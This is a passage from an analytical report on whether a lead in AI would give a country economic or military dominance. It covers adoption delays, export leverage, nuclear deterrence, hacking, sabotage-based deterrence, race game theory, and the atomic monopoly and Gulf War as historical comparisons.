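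The second delay depends partly on wages. A company has little reason to replace a worker who earns $3,000 a year with a machine that costs $20,000, even if the machine would be a bargain where workers earn $30,000. To be equally attractive at the lower wage, the machine would have to cost a tenth as much, or $2,000.

Poorer countries may not have to wait long for AI software to become affordable. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the price of AI at a given level of performance has been falling at least ninefold a year, so a tenfold price disadvantage would delay a country by about a year. Robots and other machines get cheaper much more slowly. If their cost halved every three years, the same disadvantage would delay it by about ten years. AI should therefore shorten the delay more for office work than for farming, mining and construction, which make up more of the economy in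 most poor countries.

Better AI could also make up for some of the skills that poor countries lack. A Nigerian company that can't find enough chemical engineers might use AI to help run a chemical plant. Better models already seem to help some followers. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better. In Japan, use rose from 22.5% to 24.7% in one quarter.

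This suggests that AI will reduce both delays, but the first much more than the second. There is little evidence on the second, because few companies anywhere have reorganised their work around AI. A poor country also has to borrow at higher interest rates to buy machines. It may lack the reliable electricity to run them, and although AI can help plan power stations, they still need funding.

### What a delay costs

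The cost of a delay depends on how much AI speeds up growth. Suppose AI gradually raises the leader's growth rate by some amount and then does the same for a follower after a delay. The follower misses the extra growth for the length of the delay. Once both are growing at the same rate again, the gap stops widening, and the leader's income relative to the follower's has risen by a factor of

e^(delay in years × extra growth per year).

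The table applies this to two forecasts from the previous section: the 1.5 points of extra growth that Goldman Sachs expects, and a rise in growth from 2% to the 18% that Korinek and Suh project if AI can do all work.

| Delay | 1.5 points of extra growth | 16 points of extra growth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Leader gains 1% on the follower | Leader gains 11% |
| 1 year | 1.5% | 17% |
| 10 years | 16% | 5 times |

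CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was roughly eight months behind American models. If China used AI as widely as the United States and this delay were its only disadvantage, it would lose about a tenth of its relative income even under the very high growth forecast. That loss would be serious, but far too small to make the United States dominant.

A ten-year delay under the same forecast would widen the gap between rich and poor countries fivefold within a few decades, as much as the gap between Britain and Mali has widened since 1800. The poorer country would still gain a great deal. If the acceleration took 15 years and underlying growth was 2%, its income would be about 5.5 times as high after 25 years, compared with about 27 times for the leader.

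The calculation may understate how far followers would fall behind, because it assumes that they eventually automate as much as the leader, and many countries never fully adopted earlier technologies. The calculation also assumes that growth settles at a constant rate. If growth kept accelerating, as in Davidson's model, even a short delay would produce a gap that kept widening.

On these numbers, a lead in AI gives a country much less advantage over a close competitor than over countries that are slow to adopt it. Mali is not a military rival of the United States, so its falling further behind would not by itself change the balance of power between them. But falling further behind could leave many countries dependent on a few AI suppliers.

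### How dependence gives the leader power

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how trade can become a weapon. Global networks tend to run through a few central points, such as the SWIFT system that banks use to send payment messages. A government with legal authority over one of these points can use it to watch other countries or cut them off. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks because of European sanctions, which made it very hard for Iran to get paid for its exports.

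AI could create the same kind of power. Suppose a country's output rises from 100 to 150 because it uses American AI. If the United States cuts off access, output falls back to 100, or lower if companies no longer have the staff who used to do the work. If the country can switch to a Chinese model that supports an output of 145, the United States can threaten it with a loss of only 5.

The value of a threat to cut off AI exports, like the price of AI, depends on the customer's next-best alternative. Five American companies may compete so hard that foreign customers keep nearly all the gains. But all five would have to obey an American export ban, so none of them would be an alternative if the government imposed one. The United States could therefore have enormous leverage in a crisis even if its lead earns it only modest profits in normal times.

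This leverage is almost all-or-nothing. It depends less on the size of the lead than on whether a supplier outside the leader's control will sell adequate AI. A country with AI only slightly better than its rival's could have great power over third countries if the rival refused to supply them, but even a year's lead could give it little if they could buy a good enough older model elsewhere.

How quickly a cut-off hurts depends on what the country was buying.

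| Import | What happens if supply stops | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Existing chips keep working, but the country can't easily add more | Chips from another country, or more efficient software |
| Cloud services | Companies can lose access to software and data at once | Data centres elsewhere, which take time to build or rent |
| Closed models | Access ends at once | Another company's model or an open-weight one |
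| Open-weight models | Downloaded copies keep working, but new versions may not come | Other open-weight models, or further training at home |

### Recent cases

American controls on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022 and became stricter in 2023 and 2024, show how slowly a restriction on hardware can work. The Council on Foreign Relations says the lack of advanced chips has slowed China's large-scale training of frontier models. But Chinese companies kept using the American chips they already had or could still buy, and their models have stayed within months of the frontier. The controls have probably made China's AI worse than it would otherwise have been, but they have not come close to stopping it.

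Cutting off a service works faster. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court and Microsoft restored the services within days. The case involved ordinary office software, but the disruption would have been worse for a company that relied on AI to run its refinery. The sanctions were European, so the leading country's government isn't the only one that can interrupt supply.

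AI companies restrict access on their own initiative too. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its services. When it announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave early access only to selected organisations because it feared that others would use the model for cyberattacks. These organisations could look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had the same tool, so even a few months of exclusive access can matter in a field such as hacking.

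Threats also lead customers to look for other suppliers. France announced in early 2026 that government bodies would replace some Microsoft products and other American platforms with French ones. If enough countries do the same, the United States will lose sales and leverage. A government that wants to keep its leverage therefore has reason to use it rarely.

The United States also depends on other countries. China dominates the mining and processing of rare earths, which American companies need for AI hardware, and has restricted exports of them to gain leverage. The Netherlands has similar leverage through ASML, which makes chip-printing machines. During the 2026 war, Iran's attempts to block the Strait of Hormuz raised energy prices and disrupted supplies of helium from Qatar, which chip factories use for cooling. None of this leverage requires a leading AI model. If the United States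 cut China off from chips, it could run short of the materials to make more.

### Open models and second suppliers

Open-weight models are the best protection against losing access to a closed one, because no one can switch off a copy that a country has already downloaded. According to Raschka's December 2026 figures, the best open model was about three months behind the best closed models, so a country that switched to it would fall back by a few months. People using it to translate documents or answer customers' questions might hardly notice the difference.

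Customers can also change suppliers quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a RAND study of visits to American and Chinese AI websites in 135 countries. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese share of visits rose by ten percentage points to 13% in two months. By August it had fallen back to about 6%, while the American share was 93%. These figures probably understate the use of Chinese AI because they exclude models that people download and run themselves.

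The speed of both changes suggests that few users were tied to one supplier. But opening a different chatbot is much easier than replacing an AI agent that has access to a bank's records and works with hundreds of its programs. As companies build AI more deeply into their work, they will gain more from it and find it harder to switch suppliers. Many will also struggle to go back to working without AI.

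An open model also needs chips to run on. The World Bank estimates that low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in shared commercial data centres, and lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India, have 5%. A country that runs a Chinese model on rented American computers has protected itself against losing the model, but the United States can still cut off its access to the computers.

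China could become a second supplier of chips and cloud services as well as models, but for now it is short of advanced chips itself and has few to export. A country that relied on China instead of the United States would also give the Chinese government the leverage that the American government would otherwise have had. Buying from both countries would be safer, provided that neither required buyers to use its technology exclusively.

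Owning all the computing power they use for AI would be too expensive for most countries, but they may not need to. Suppose a country rents 95% of its computing power from abroad and owns the other 5%. If that 5% can run an open model for its hospitals, banks and power grid, the country would lose most of the economic gains from AI if it were cut off, but its essential services could keep running. It would have more time to find another supplier and less reason to give in at once.

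## Whether better AI brings military dominance

A country with better AI might use it to win a war or to make threats that its rivals are afraid to ignore. A small edge can matter more in war than in trade, because the winner may take territory or topple a government while the loser gets nothing. How much more it matters depends on the type of conflict.

### How a small edge becomes a victory

Theorists describe the link between strength and victory with a *contest function*. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the best-known one to study competition for political favours, and Jack Hirshleifer applied it to war. If two sides have strengths x and y, the first side's chance of winning is

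p = x^m / (x^m + y^m).

The exponent m measures how reliably the stronger side wins. If m is 0, both sides are equally likely to win. The table gives the stronger side's chance of winning for three higher values of m.

| Edge in strength | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 52.5% | 62% |
| 10% | 52% | 72% | 99% |
| 100% | 67% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

A 10% edge hardly matters when m is 1 but almost guarantees victory when m is 50. Even when m is 50, a 1% edge leaves the outcome in doubt. A contest with a high m therefore works much as if a lead became decisive above some threshold, although the chance of winning rises smoothly with the size of the lead.

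Hirshleifer also studied contests whose outcome depends on the difference in strength rather than the ratio. Suppose a lead of 110 to 100 gives a 73% chance of winning such a contest. If both sides become ten times as strong, the lead is 1,100 to 1,000, and the leader is almost certain to win. In Tullock's version, the leader's chance would not change because the ratio is the same. Nobody knows which version fits AI better.

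### What would make AI contests steep or flat

The value of m depends largely on how much luck affects the outcome. Bad weather can decide one battle, but luck tends to average out over many. Suppose a 10% edge gives a side a 52.4% chance of winning each small engagement, and whoever wins the most engagements wins the war. The stronger side then wins about 68% of wars with 101 engagements and about 93% of wars with 1,001.

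AI could make small military advantages more decisive by letting machines fight thousands of engagements in a few hours, so that a slight edge in each adds up. Faster reactions could have the same effect. If two drones meet and the first to fire destroys the other, the side that is a tenth of a second faster may win nearly every encounter.

Other features of war also limit the advantage that better AI brings. A better targeting system is little use to an army that has run out of ammunition. Unpredictability also protects the weaker side. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND volume, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of a general who privately tosses a coin to choose a line of attack. Even a superintelligence could not predict the choice before the general gave the order.

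### When numbers beat quality

The side with better AI may also have fewer weapons. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers and quality trade off when every unit can fire at every enemy unit. Suppose one side has *A* units that each destroy *a* enemy units per day, and the other has *B* units that each destroy *b*. The first side loses *bB* units per day and the second loses *aA*. This means *aA*² and *bB*² shrink at the same rate, so the side that starts with the larger value wins.

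Under Lanchester's *square law*, a force's fighting strength is the quality of its units times the square of their number, so a force half the size of its enemy needs units four times as good to fight to a draw.

A small edge still produces a lopsided result if both sides fight to the end. If each side has 100 units and one side's units are 10% better, that side destroys the other and has about 30 units left. If the units are equally good but one side has 110 and the other 100, the larger side finishes with about 46. Real armies retreat, hide or dig in long before the end, so actual results are usually less lopsided.

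Under the square law, a country with twice as many drones could hold off a rival whose drones were up to four times as effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly suggest that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and that robotics has advanced too slowly to let AI mass-produce them soon. China's strength in manufacturing could then make up for slightly worse AI. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains from AGI may go to whichever country uses it to make its arms industry far more efficient, which would also give that country more weapons.

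Fearon also guesses that better sensors and targeting will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground. The evidence from drones is mixed, since they helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh but helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances. He accepts that the first country to use AI well on the battlefield might seize limited territory. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the first stage of an attack on Taiwan.

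### Why nuclear weapons change the contest

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion.

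Besides winning battles, better AI would therefore have to destroy the rival's *second-strike capability*, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) consider three ways to do this. A country could find and destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in a "splendid first strike", cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles after their launch. They think AI could help with all three but is unlikely to make any of them reliable.

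### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find on submarines. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy explained that submarines can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and that seawater blocks radar. Searchers therefore rely mostly on sound, which the sea distorts and ship noise drowns out. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

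AI might find submarines by combining weak clues from many sensors. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellites might pick up the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Underwater drones could follow up possible sightings. But covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of sensors, and rivals could sabotage the ones in disputed waters.

The defender can also confuse the search cheaply by jamming signals or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. It can keep its submarines close to home, where its own forces can protect them. Fearon mentions a suggestion that the United States could hide some in Lake Superior and Russia in Lake Baikal, where no enemy submarine hunters could reach them.

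Missiles on trucks look easier for AI to find. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could search them much faster. Half an hour after it was last sighted, a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If AI cuts the delay to five minutes, the area shrinks to 35 square kilometres, which an attacker could cover with far fewer warheads.

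Doubling the truck's speed also quadruples the area. The defender can also hang nets over roads and build dummy launchers. With 900 dummies among 100 real launchers, even an AI that identified 90% of the real ones would miss ten. These defences don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data accurately enough for a splendid first strike may be too complex for any computer. Fearon largely agrees, but Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. The argument from cheap countermeasures seems stronger, because it doesn't require proof that a superintelligence could never do this computation.

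### Stopping the missiles or the order to fire

Missile defence has to track warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within half an hour. AI could help by telling real warheads from decoys and perhaps by designing lighter interceptors. But a decoy is usually much cheaper than an interceptor, so the attacker can add targets faster than the defender can add defences. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

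Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances. Fearon points out that a government could also smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs.

An attack on command systems could be quicker, because it might need only software. Lalwani says the American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts. AI could help hackers disable some of them or at least delay the order to retaliate, giving the attacker more time to destroy submarines and launchers. But the most important parts have little or no connection to the internet, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Hackers also can't test their software on the real system without risking discovery, and a discovered test could look like the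 start of a nuclear attack.

Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed its leaders. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports that some American strategists have suggested the United States may need an automated system based on AI.

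Automating nuclear launch makes a first strike less tempting, but a false alarm could then start a war with no human to stop it. In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. Automation might appeal most to weaker countries that are losing ground.

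### How good a first strike would have to be

An attacker may not need any one method to be perfect. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike* that AI-assisted research could improve detection, missile guidance and missile defence together. Better defence would let the attacker tolerate an imperfect strike.

Returns to better AI are very steep when it improves both first strikes and missile defence. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear missiles. If a first strike destroys 90% of them and missile defence stops half of the rest, 15 get through. If AI raises those rates to 99% and 90%, an average of 0.3 get through. Even then, there is about a 26% chance that at least one gets through, assuming each missile's fate is independent.

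Whether a government would accept that risk depends partly on politics. According to Winter-Levy, most academic experts think that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. American policy has long given more weight to *damage limitation*, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If leaders agree, AI could make nuclear threats more credible well before it made a splendid first strike possible.

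The missiles' fates would not be independent, though. If one kind of decoy fooled the attacker's AI, dozens of real launchers could survive at once. Nobody can rehearse the whole attack, so a president would have to trust an estimate that no test could confirm. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an AI system's claim to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon, let alone order an attack based on it.

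These are good reasons to doubt that a small lead in AI would let one great power disarm another. They are weaker for countries that have few weapons and can't hide them well, since an attacker would have much less to find.

### Whether defenders could respond in time

Countermeasures protect a country only if it adopts them before its rival strikes. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could change the nuclear balance that has held since the late 1950s. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that nuclear weapons only give a country time to make its retaliation more secure, and that a country without comparable AI would do this too slowly and eventually lose its power to resist.

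Nuclear forces change slowly. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly sped up a rival's research, the rival might find new ways to defeat these weapons faster than the United States could modify them. They think it safer to prepare many different ways to retaliate, including ones the United States has developed but never deployed, although they admit this could start an arms race.

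The attacker also has to build things. It might put a better algorithm into service in weeks, but filling an ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors would take years, and rivals would see it happening. They could deploy dummy launchers and nets much sooner. Fast progress in AI therefore favours the attacker most when the breakthrough is in software that makes better use of existing sensors.

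That case is worrying partly because the defender might not notice the other side's progress. Winter-Levy points out that the United States could greatly improve its analysis of satellite images without any visible change in its forces. If this happened within months, a rival might be vulnerable before it knew it had to respond.

Such periods of vulnerability have happened before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. It never became good enough for a splendid first strike, and the Soviet Union eventually adapted. Winter-Levy thinks bureaucracy and fear of failure would slow the leading country down even during very rapid AI progress. But he and Lalwani both accept that such progress could change their conclusion.

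### When a lead in hacking matters

An attack on a computer network has many steps, and one failure can stop it, so a small improvement in AI can make attacks succeed much more often. When British and American government testers tried models on a simulated company network, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and the best American models did so in six or seven. If every step were equally hard, the success rate per step would be about 93% for Kimi K3 and almost 99% for the American models.

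The value of a lead in AI also depends on the target. A weak model may break into a company that hasn't installed basic security updates as easily as the best model, so a lead helps little there. It matters most against well-protected networks, such as those of armed forces.

A few months of exclusive access to a better model could help either an attacker or a defender, but the advantage would shrink as rivals got similar models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even the countries most skilled at hacking have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks during wars. Most of that record predates the latest models, so it is only weak evidence of what they could do.

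Fearon adds that hacking could make both sides more cautious. If generals can't be sure their own systems will work, they may be less willing to start a complicated operation. This helps keep the peace only while both sides have the same doubts.

### Why rivals might attack first

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. It assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. On those assumptions, a government that believes a rival's AI will soon be able to disarm it has reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories first.

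They see only three ways for a country to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals don't realise how important superintelligence is, which contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed.
- It keeps the project secret, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale.
- Its rivals think they can win the race themselves, which means that the race is close and the country might lose.

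Whether a rival should attack the leader's AI project can depend on how likely it thinks it is to be dominated otherwise, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the rival counts being dominated as a loss of 100 and thinks this is 60% likely if it does nothing. An attack would have a 70% chance of stopping the project, but also a 30% chance of starting a war, which the rival counts as a loss of 80. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 60. Attacking has an expected loss of 42, with 18 from the remaining risk of domination and 24 from the risk of war. If the rival thought domination only 20% likely, the expected loss would be 20 for doing nothing and 30 for attacking. Attacking has the lower expected loss when the rival puts the chance of domination above about 34%.

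In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller emphasises that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. So even if Fearon is correct that AI can't deliver a splendid first strike, fear of one could still start a war. Government Executive (2018) reported RAND's warning that even a modest improvement in AI's ability to track missiles might make a nuclear power feel much less secure.

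AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes. Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could judge their relative strength so differently that each expects to win a war. Public claims about dominance add to the danger. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which China and Russia could reasonably take as a threat.

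Their argument is persuasive against anyone who thinks a decisive advantage is close and obvious to everyone, but it is weaker if governments are unsure. An attack on American data centres would risk a nuclear war now to prevent a danger that might never arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, although that danger was far easier to understand than superintelligence is today.

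### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the same fear could keep the peace. They propose a form of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If any country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start by secretly spoiling its training runs, then attack its computers openly, and bomb its data centres only as a last resort. If every country expected this, none would have much to gain from trying to dominate.

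They think this already describes the leading AI powers' situation. To keep it stable, they say, governments should make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of them to avoid mistakes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether governments should adopt this strategy. Sabotage can destroy a data centre, but algorithms and chips would keep improving until a country could train dangerous AI without a huge, easily identified site. Deterrence might therefore delay superintelligence, but it is unlikely to prevent it forever.

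The time might still be useful for safety research or negotiations. But sabotage could become more dangerous as AI improves. A leading laboratory could use its AI to find and fix weaknesses in its own computers. If rivals could no longer hack the laboratory, they would have to choose between firing missiles and accepting defeat. A large lead would then weaken rivals' ability to deter the leader when they most needed it.

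Mistakes are also likely. A government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training its most advanced model there. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but countries have not agreed how much AI progress is too much. Generous and colleagues warn that a gap of only a few months could bring a massive strategic advantage and provoke attacks on AI infrastructure. They also point out that nobody knows how much AI progress each country would tolerate from a rival.

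Sabotage, like the theft of models, lets a follower close the gap without making better AI. A leader that provokes an attack on its data centres may lose its advantage before it can use that advantage.

### How doubts about dominance change the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how much the case for racing depends on a decisive advantage. Two countries each choose whether to race to AGI or hold back. Higher payoffs are better, but only their order is meant to matter.

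| Outcome | The case for racing | With the dangers of a race added | With a decisive advantage also in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

In the case for racing, the two countries face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, racing brings a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if the other races, it brings 2 instead of 0. Both therefore race and get 2, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

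Adding the dangers of a race, such as war or losing control of AI, lowers each country's payoff to 1 if both race. This doesn't change what each country should do, since 1 is still better than 0.

If a country doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, its payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 3, the same as when both hold back. It then gains nothing by racing if it is sure its rival will hold back.

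Even with this change, racing is still slightly better on these numbers if there is any chance that the rival will race, because it protects the country from getting 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the rival's choice depends on what the country does. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race too, whereas one that holds back can use agreements or threats to keep the rival from racing.

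The game would change more if racing alone were worth a little less than mutual restraint, say 2.5 instead of 3. A country would then do better to hold back if it thought the chance of its rival racing was below one third. This resembles what Katzke and Futerman call a *trust dilemma*, in which countries prefer mutual restraint but race if they expect others to. Inspections could solve it by showing each country that the other was holding back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a country would still gain by cheating.

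The payoff of 0 for the country that falls behind matters as much as the payoff for winning. If AI brings no decisive advantage, that country is unlikely to lose everything, so its payoff should arguably be higher. If that payoff were 2, the country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced, since joining the race would bring only 1.

A government could raise that number by making its nuclear forces and computer networks harder to defeat. Similarly, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down.

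## What historical comparisons show

No country has yet had a large enough lead in AI to show how much advantage it brings, so people argue from earlier technologies. Those who expect a decisive advantage cite the atomic bomb, the Gulf War and colonial conquest, those who expect a proportionate one cite electricity, and both cite the Industrial Revolution. A comparison is useful only if AI resembles the earlier technology in whatever decided the outcome, such as how easily rivals could copy it or how long it took to build in quantity.

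### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Between those tests, only the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city in a single flight. This is the clearest historical example of a level threshold, yet the United States did not come to dominate the world. During those years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the communists were winning the civil war in China.

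Commenters on the LessWrong post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* disagree about whether the United States chose not to dominate its rivals or never had the means. The records mostly support the second explanation, at least until 1949.

The United States had very few atomic bombs during its monopoly. The stockpile was two in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949 (Department of Energy, 1993). In September 1945, American air force planners had asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. The stockpile did not pass 123 until 1949, the year the monopoly ended, and did not pass 466 until 1952.

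The bombs were also hard to use. In August 1946 Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, warned that the United States had no organisation able to assemble one at short notice, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Until the end of 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry the bombs. These were slow, propeller-driven aircraft, and the Soviet Union was starting to build jet fighters.

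In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated what an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would achieve (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target, and expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. But it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had recently won the Second World War despite losing roughly ten times as many people.

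The United States also lacked the will to exploit its lead in atomic weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own bombs, but the government never adopted the idea. Washington cut the armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million within two years, and in 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategy paper from 1950, rejected a preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. According to the paper, the country's atomic capability could open the way to victory in a long war but was "not sufficient by itself" to improve its position in the Cold War.

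American leaders also expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how decisions about diplomacy and demobilisation depended on forecasts of when it would end. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, spoke of up to 20 years. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* recounts that after the test, the Air Force secretary admitted Soviet technical capacity was greater than even the most pessimistic experts had believed. A government that expects its lead to last has little reason to use it quickly, and may discover its mistake only after the lead is gone.

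Later American leads in nuclear weapons did not bring dominance either. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of similar design three years later. Norris (2013) argues in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched every such advance, and that the United States could never sustain or exploit its superiority. By 1967 the United States had 31,255 warheads, but the Soviet Union had more than enough to retaliate.

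Unlike bombs, software is trivial to mass-produce, as a commenter on the LessWrong post points out. The United States took four years to go from two bombs to 170, whereas a laboratory with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a new model the day it finishes training. A lead in hacking could therefore become usable much faster than the lead in bombs did, though a lead in designing missiles or drones could not.

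The other difference favours the follower. The Soviet Union had no atomic weapons between 1945 and 1949, but the United States' main rivals in AI and military power now have them. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects these weapons to protect the rivals even from a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage.

### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he attributes the coalition's victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292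 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

If AI made military progress ten times as fast, as Aschenbrenner imagines, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of progress at the ordinary pace. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, which would equal about six years. Armies often use equipment much older than that, so even at that speed the current lead would probably not produce a victory as one-sided as the Gulf War.

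*Victory Misunderstood* (1996), by the military analyst Stephen Biddle, argues that technology only partly explains why the coalition lost so few soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its quick victory of 1967. Air attacks had not removed the opposition, since about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived them and at least 600 fought back. Better tanks were also only part of the explanation. US Marines in 1960s tanks lost fewer of them than the US Army did with its newest model, the M1A1. In training exercises in the Californian desert, American units with M1A1s almost always lost to a highly skilled force playing an enemy with Soviet-designed T-72s.

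Biddle's best evidence comes from the Battle of 73 Easting on 26 February 1991. An American cavalry regiment destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one to enemy fire. The Iraqis had parked their tanks behind mounds of loose sand, which gave away their positions and barely slowed American shells. Their outposts also failed to warn them that the Americans were coming, so many crews were outside their vehicles when the attack began.

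Researchers later rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation and changed the two sides' equipment and mistakes.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the battle | Poor positions and no warning, as in the battle | 2 |
| As in the battle | No warning | 5 |
| As in the battle | Poor positions | About 2 |
| As in the battle | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
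| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

With the same technology, American losses ranged from two vehicles to almost 50 (more than 70% of their force). Thermal sights let the Americans see through a sandstorm but helped little against Iraqi tanks that were properly dug in below ground level. American skill also mattered. The regiment lost more than 25 vehicles if it arrived strung out instead of in a tight formation, even with its full technological advantage and both Iraqi mistakes.

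Biddle concludes that technology and differences in skill multiplied each other's effects. Better weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, but matter much less between armies of equal skill. If AI works the same way, a lead could let a country decisively defeat an unskilled army but give it only a modest advantage over a skilled one.

The simulation covers only one battle, and its error-free Iraqis fight as well as American troops in every respect, which is a very demanding standard. Biddle's critic Daryl Press argued that either better technology or better skill would have been enough for a one-sided victory. Biddle replied in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) that this would explain an easy victory, but not losses so far below those of earlier easy victories. Press's question of what is enough for a one-sided victory is arguably more important for judging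 a lead in AI, because a country can dominate its rivals without winning with as few losses as the coalition did. But few governments would start a war if they expected to lose most of the attacking force.

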